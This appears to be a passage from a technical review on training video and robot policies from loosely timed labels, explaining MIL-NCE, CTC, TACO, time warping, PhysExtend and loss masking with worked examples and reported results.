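Each training clip lasts 3.2 seconds. Instead of pairing it only with the words spoken at that moment, the method collects several narrations from around the same time as candidates. One network $f$ turns a video $x$ into a vector, and another, $g$, does the same for a narration $y$. The score of a pair is $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, which is high when the two vectors match well. For clip $i$, let $A_i$ be the total score of the candidate pairs and $B_i$ the total score of a set of mismatched pairs. The loss is

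$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{A_i}{A_i + B_i}.$$

Training raises the candidates' total score relative to the mismatched pairs, so a single good candidate is enough to make the loss small.

Suppose a clip shows somebody picking up a block. The sentence spoken during the clip is "this drawer always sticks", which scores 1 against the clip. The next two sentences are "so I pick up the block", which scores 8, and "and in it goes", which scores 1. The mismatched pairs have a total score of 10. An ordinary contrastive loss would use only the sentence about the drawer, giving a ratio of 1/11, and would train the networks to match that sentence to the clip. MIL-NCE adds up the scores of all three sentences, giving a ratio of 10/20. Its gradient raises each candidate's score in proportion to that candidate's share of the three-sentence total, so 80% of the increase goes to the sentence about picking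 up the block.

At the start of training, the scores are close to random and the method can't tell which candidate is right. It has to rely on repetition across varied clips. For example, sentences about picking things up recur near clips of people doing so, while the remarks around them change. Miech and colleagues trained a video network this way from scratch, and it outperformed the self-supervised methods published at the time at recognising actions, locating them and finding clips from text.

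The desk recording would be a harder case. If every recording contains the same four subtasks within 12 seconds, each clip has the same four candidate descriptions. When the mismatched pairs all come from other tasks, a network could match "close the drawer" to the clip of the drawer being opened and still get a low loss. Recordings with different combinations of subtasks would remove this ambiguity.

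The loss also can't recover an event that nobody described. Most of the sentences that Han and colleagues checked in HowTo100M described nothing visible, so many groups may contain no correct candidate. The sum ignores the order of the candidates, so if a presenter describes two steps in reverse but both sentences are nearby, MIL-NCE can still match each sentence to its clip. It can't fix the order inside a single sentence, because it treats the sentence as one unit.

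### Aligning frames with an ordered list

Sometimes only the order of the labels is reliable. In speech recognition, for example, a transcript gives the words in order but not when the speaker said each one. Alex Graves and colleagues introduced connectionist temporal classification (CTC) for such data in 2006. CTC adds up the probabilities of every alignment consistent with the transcript, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

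For example, a six-frame clip might have the ordered labels "open the drawer" and "pick up the block". Each frame must have one of these labels, and the boundary can fall after any of the first five frames. A network gives each frame a probability of showing the drawer opening and assigns the remaining probability to picking up the block.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Frame 6 |
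|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of picking up | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Choosing the more likely label for each frame would give open, open, pick, open, pick, pick, which contradicts the list. The probability of a valid alignment is the product of the six probabilities along it. With the boundary after frame 4, for example, it is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.145$.

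| Boundary after | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.023 | 6.5% |
| Frame 2 | 0.093 | 25.9% |
| Frame 3 | 0.062 | 17.3% |
| Frame 4 | 0.145 | 40.3% |
| Frame 5 | 0.036 | 10.1% |

The total is 0.360, and CTC trains the network to increase it. The most probable boundary is after frame 4, but the total also includes the other boundaries. Frame 3 on its own had a 40% chance of showing the drawer opening. Given the order, the chance rises to 68%, the combined share of the last three rows.

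Listing every alignment soon becomes impractical. The desk recording has 360 frames at 30 a second and four labels, which allow about 7.6 million alignments. A recursion gives the same total with about 1,440 running totals. Let $\alpha_t(l)$ be the probability of all alignments that have reached label $l$ by frame $t$, and $p_t(l)$ the network's probability for that label at frame $t$. Then

$$\alpha_t(l) = p_t(l)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(l) + \alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\big].$$

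The bracket covers the only two possibilities, staying on the same label or moving on from the previous one. In the example, the running total for picking up the block goes 0, 0.18, 0.54, 0.248, 0.36, 0.360.

Standard CTC also has a blank label, which can cover frames that belong to no item on the list, such as a pause, or separate two identical labels in a row. Without it, a "pick, pick, place, place" sequence like those in Wei and colleagues' shopping tasks would look the same as one long pick followed by one long place, unless the labels also named the objects.

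If the description reverses the two steps, the same method still returns an alignment. The total falls to 0.0011, and the best boundary is after frame 1, so the method labels the first frame "pick up the block" and all the others "open the drawer", including the two that most clearly show the arm picking up the block. Alignment can't correct the order of the steps because it takes that order as given.

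A very low total could still act as a warning. Comparing the scores of both orders would favour the right one here by a factor of more than 300. But this works only if the network learned what the actions look like from mostly correct lists. If most of the lists are reversed, it may learn each action under the other's name.

### Alignment and cloning together

Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, brought this idea to robot learning. Each demonstration comes with a sketch, an ordered list of the subtasks it contains with no times. Every kind of subtask has its own policy, and each policy has an additional stop action. If $\pi_l$ is the policy for item $l$ on the list, the recursion becomes

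$$\alpha_t(l) = \pi_l(a_t \mid o_t)\Big[\alpha_{t-1}(l)\big(1-\pi_l(\text{stop}\mid o_t)\big) + \alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{stop}\mid o_t)\Big].$$

The recorded action now helps find the boundary. If the drawer policy gives the arm's movement in a frame a low probability and the block policy gives it a high one, the frame probably belongs to the block subtask. TACO maximises the final total, which trains the movements, the stop signals and the alignment together.

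Shiarlis and colleagues compared their method with a two-stage method that uses CTC to choose one alignment and then clones each segment. They also trained policies on the true boundaries. The tasks were moving to coloured points in a set order, playing a simple crafting game, and entering a PIN on a number pad with a simulated robot arm. For the two-stage method, the table gives results for the better of two network designs.

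| Test | Steps aligned correctly, TACO | Steps aligned correctly, two-stage | Performance of the two-stage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 95.3% | 89.0% | Poor |
| Crafting | 95.6% | 57.1% | Little reward |
| PIN, from joint angles | 99.8% | 93.4% | No complete PINs |
| PIN, from images | 99.0% | 84.6% | No complete PINs |

With enough demonstrations, policies trained with TACO performed nearly as well as those trained on true boundaries, and they performed better on the joint-angle version of the PIN task. Shiarlis and colleagues think training on many possible alignments exposes each policy to more data and reduces overfitting. This fits the suggestion that some variation in boundaries can help a policy start from more states.

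The two-stage results suggest that even small boundary errors can matter. In the joint-angle test, a demonstration of four digits lasted about 200 steps, and each press averaged 50. If 6.6% of the steps had the wrong label and the errors all lay beside the three inner boundaries, each boundary was off by only four or five steps. Yet these policies never entered a complete PIN, while policies trained on the true boundaries did. Shiarlis and colleagues explain a similar failure in the navigation test by noting that the states just before and after a switch look alike but call for different actions. With a squared-error loss, a few misplaced steps then teach the policy to average the two actions.

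This comes close to the comparison missing from the language studies, because the policies cloned the same kind of demonstrations with either exact or estimated boundaries. But each label was a symbol that selected a separate network, and the estimated boundaries also determined the stop signals, so the policies may have failed at stopping rather than moving. The evidence on alignment is also inconsistent, because the paper's text describes the two-stage method as unable to align the PIN demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the 93.4% figure.

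TACO requires the sketch to list every subtask in the right order, and the subtasks to follow one another without a pause. If a side behaviour occurs between two steps, the method has to assign it to one of them. Training can also settle too early on a bad alignment. Shiarlis and colleagues counter this by randomly switching off parts of the networks so that the favoured alignment keeps changing. They tested only in simulation and note that their sketches are much more rigid than ordinary language.

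### Time warping and unmatched items

Dynamic time warping aligns two recordings of the same task made at different speeds. Let $d(i,j)$ measure how different frame $i$ of one recording is from frame $j$ of the other. The lowest total cost of matching the recordings up to those frames is

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Tracing back along the path with the smallest total difference between frames shows which frames match. If the drawer takes four seconds to open in a labelled recording and six in another, the path matches the end of the fourth second to the end of the sixth, and the boundary is placed there in the second recording. Wei and colleagues used time warping this way for one group of two-armed robots, comparing the full movements of the joints.

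Ordinary time warping has to match every frame to something. A failed grasp that occurs in only one of the recordings will therefore stretch a neighbouring action. Some variants allow the alignment to drop an item at a fixed price $\delta$, which adds the option

$$D(i-1,j) + \delta$$

to the minimum. In the six-frame example, let the cost of matching a frame to a label be $-\ln p$. Labelling frame 3 "open the drawer" costs $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. If dropping a frame costs 0.6, the cheapest alignment drops frame 3, gives frames 1, 2 and 4 to the drawer, and gives frames 5 and 6 to the block.

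The same option lets the method drop a description of something that never happened, or a narrator's joke. This makes alignment usable when the list has extra items or the recording contains unmentioned behaviour. The penalty for dropping is difficult to set, though. At 0.6, the method drops any frame whose assigned label has a probability below about 55%. Those frames could include an unusual but correct grasp, or the start of a reach that still looks like the end of the previous action. Reversed descriptions also remain a problem when both actions happened, because the method can drop one of the descriptions but can't swap them.

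### Moving the boundaries before training

Another approach is to correct the labels and then train as usual. The simplest case is a constant offset, such as the clock fault that Li and colleagues corrected in DROID. Wei and colleagues similarly corrected boundaries that were consistently early or late relative to a grasp or release, estimating the shift from labelled recordings of the same task.

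PhysExtend, the main tool that Wei and colleagues use to transfer boundaries, handles errors that vary between recordings. It starts with at least one reference recording that people have labelled and a new recording, of length $T$, that contains the same $M$ skills in the same order. It then chooses all the boundaries together, with $0 = b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_M = T$, to minimise the total penalty

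$$J = \sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m \;+\; \lambda_d \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m \;+\; \lambda_q \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} G_m.$$

Segment $m$ runs from $b_{m-1}$ to $b_m$. The term $P_m$ penalises the segment if it falls at a different point in the recording, or in the robot's movement, than its counterpart in the reference. $L_m$ penalises an unusual duration. $G_m$ penalises the boundary $b_m$ if it doesn't fit the gripper events expected for the skill, such as closing on an object during a pick. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_q$ balance the terms.

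Suppose a second operator repeats the desk task at the same speed but waits two seconds before starting. The true inner boundaries are now at 6, 9 and 12 seconds of a 14-second recording. Stretching the reference to fit would put them at about 4.7, 8.2 and 11.7 seconds. The first is 1.3 seconds early, so the "pick up the block" segment would include more than a second of pulling the drawer. Measuring how far the arm has moved largely removes the effect of the pause, and the gripper signals help pinpoint the exact times.

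Wei and colleagues tested PhysExtend on 100 tasks, each with five human-labelled recordings that had the same sequence of skills. They compared it with Cortex, which looks for boundaries by fitting the distribution of features in the reference segments.

| | Skill F1 at 0.7, one reference | Recordings judged fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| PhysExtend | 71.0 | 69% |
| Cortex | 48.5 | 37% |

With four references, PhysExtend's F1 rose to 79.3, but its temporal F1 was only slightly higher, at 71.6. PhysExtend leads Cortex by a wide margin on both the automatic measure and the human check, though its developers ran the comparison on tasks that suit its central assumption. Wei and colleagues attribute Cortex's lower scores to changes in speed, pauses and retries, which can cause it to miss transitions. Since both methods receive the correct list of skills, nearly all of PhysExtend's remaining errors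 must be timing errors.

PhysExtend is cheap to run, with a computing cost of about $0.00003 per hour of video. It uses the robot's own signals instead of images and can process 15,952 recordings an hour on one CPU. But it can't check the wording or correct a bad reference, and it has no valid list of steps to work from if the recordings contain different steps. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded such tasks from the transfer, including a sweeping task in which some operators emptied the rubbish into a bin at the end and others didn't.

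Boundaries can also be inferred from the operator's gaze, because people tend to look at the next object just before reaching for it. Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*, recorded where operators looked while controlling a two-armed robot through a headset. Their method places a boundary where the gaze position and the image around it both change abruptly. It then finds the most common number of boundaries for the task and adjusts the thresholds for each demonstration, 1% at a time, until the demonstration has that number.

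With the adjustment, only one of 280 demonstrations of three tasks differed from the majority in its number of segments or their timing, compared with 47 without it. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the adjustment forces the segment counts to agree. The adjustment also depends on the demonstrations having the same steps. If an operator drops the block and has to pick it up again, raising the thresholds could merge the two attempts. Consistent boundaries can also be wrong, since they could all be late by the same amount.

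Takizawa and colleagues found that each segment typically ended once the operator had seen that the action was complete, and that the next began as the robot started reaching for another object. A boundary there would suit a learned stop signal better than one at the moment the gripper closes.

### Removing the losses that a wrong label would corrupt

If a label is known to be wrong, training can skip the part of the loss that depends on it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, do this in a model that watches a robot and estimates how many seconds remain until it completes an instruction. For an observation at time $t_i$ and a completion time $t_G$, the model learns two targets:

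$$v_i = \max(0,\; t_G - t_i), \qquad \Delta_i = t_{i+1} - t_i.$$

The absolute target $v_i$ is the time remaining. The relative target $\Delta_i$ is the time between two observations, and it can be negative because the observations are often out of order during training.

In 10% of the training samples, Huang and colleagues replace the instruction with one from another recording. They remove the loss for $v_i$ in these samples, because the old completion time doesn't apply to the new instruction. They keep the loss for $\Delta_i$. If two frames of the robot picking up a block are one second apart, that is still true when the instruction is "wipe the table". The model also learns to state that the instruction doesn't match the video.

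The same distinction helps with ordinary timing errors. If the annotated completion time is one second late, the absolute target is one second too long at every moment before the action's actual end, but all the relative targets are still correct. In the main test, the model ranks attempts from worst to best. Removing the relative loss lowered its agreement with the true ranking from 0.704 to 0.578, where 1 is perfect. Removing the language training, which includes judging whether the instruction matches, lowered it to 0.622. Neither result isolates the effect of the mask.

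Huang and colleagues know which instructions are wrong because they swapped them, but in a real dataset the errors have to be found first. A model trained on these swaps might recognise an instruction from an unrelated task, but noticing that "pick up the block" starts one second late is much harder. The filter that Holk and colleagues tested only partly solved the problem, even for instructions that named a different task.

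Huang and colleagues also used their model to filter low-quality segments out of demonstrations, which raised the success rate of cloned policies from 35.0% to 42.5%. This result is encouraging for filtering in general, but the filter targeted poor behaviour rather than wrong labels.

Masking can work without an error detector if the boundaries are probably off by no more than half a second. Training can then leave out the half-second on either side of each boundary. The remaining labels are correct, and the wrong examples are removed completely, whereas a reduced weight would only weaken their effect. In the desk recording, this would discard three of the 12 seconds. But "pick up the block" would lose the start of the reach and the end of the lift, which a robot needs when it chains subtasks. A completion head would also lose its examples of finished actions.

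The discarded actions are still good data without their descriptions. A policy that accepts both text and goal images, as LangLfP does, could learn the middle of each action from the description and the transitions from goal images. Similarly, Huang and colleagues keep the relative loss when the instruction is wrong. The policy would still need another source to learn which words should start or stop each movement.
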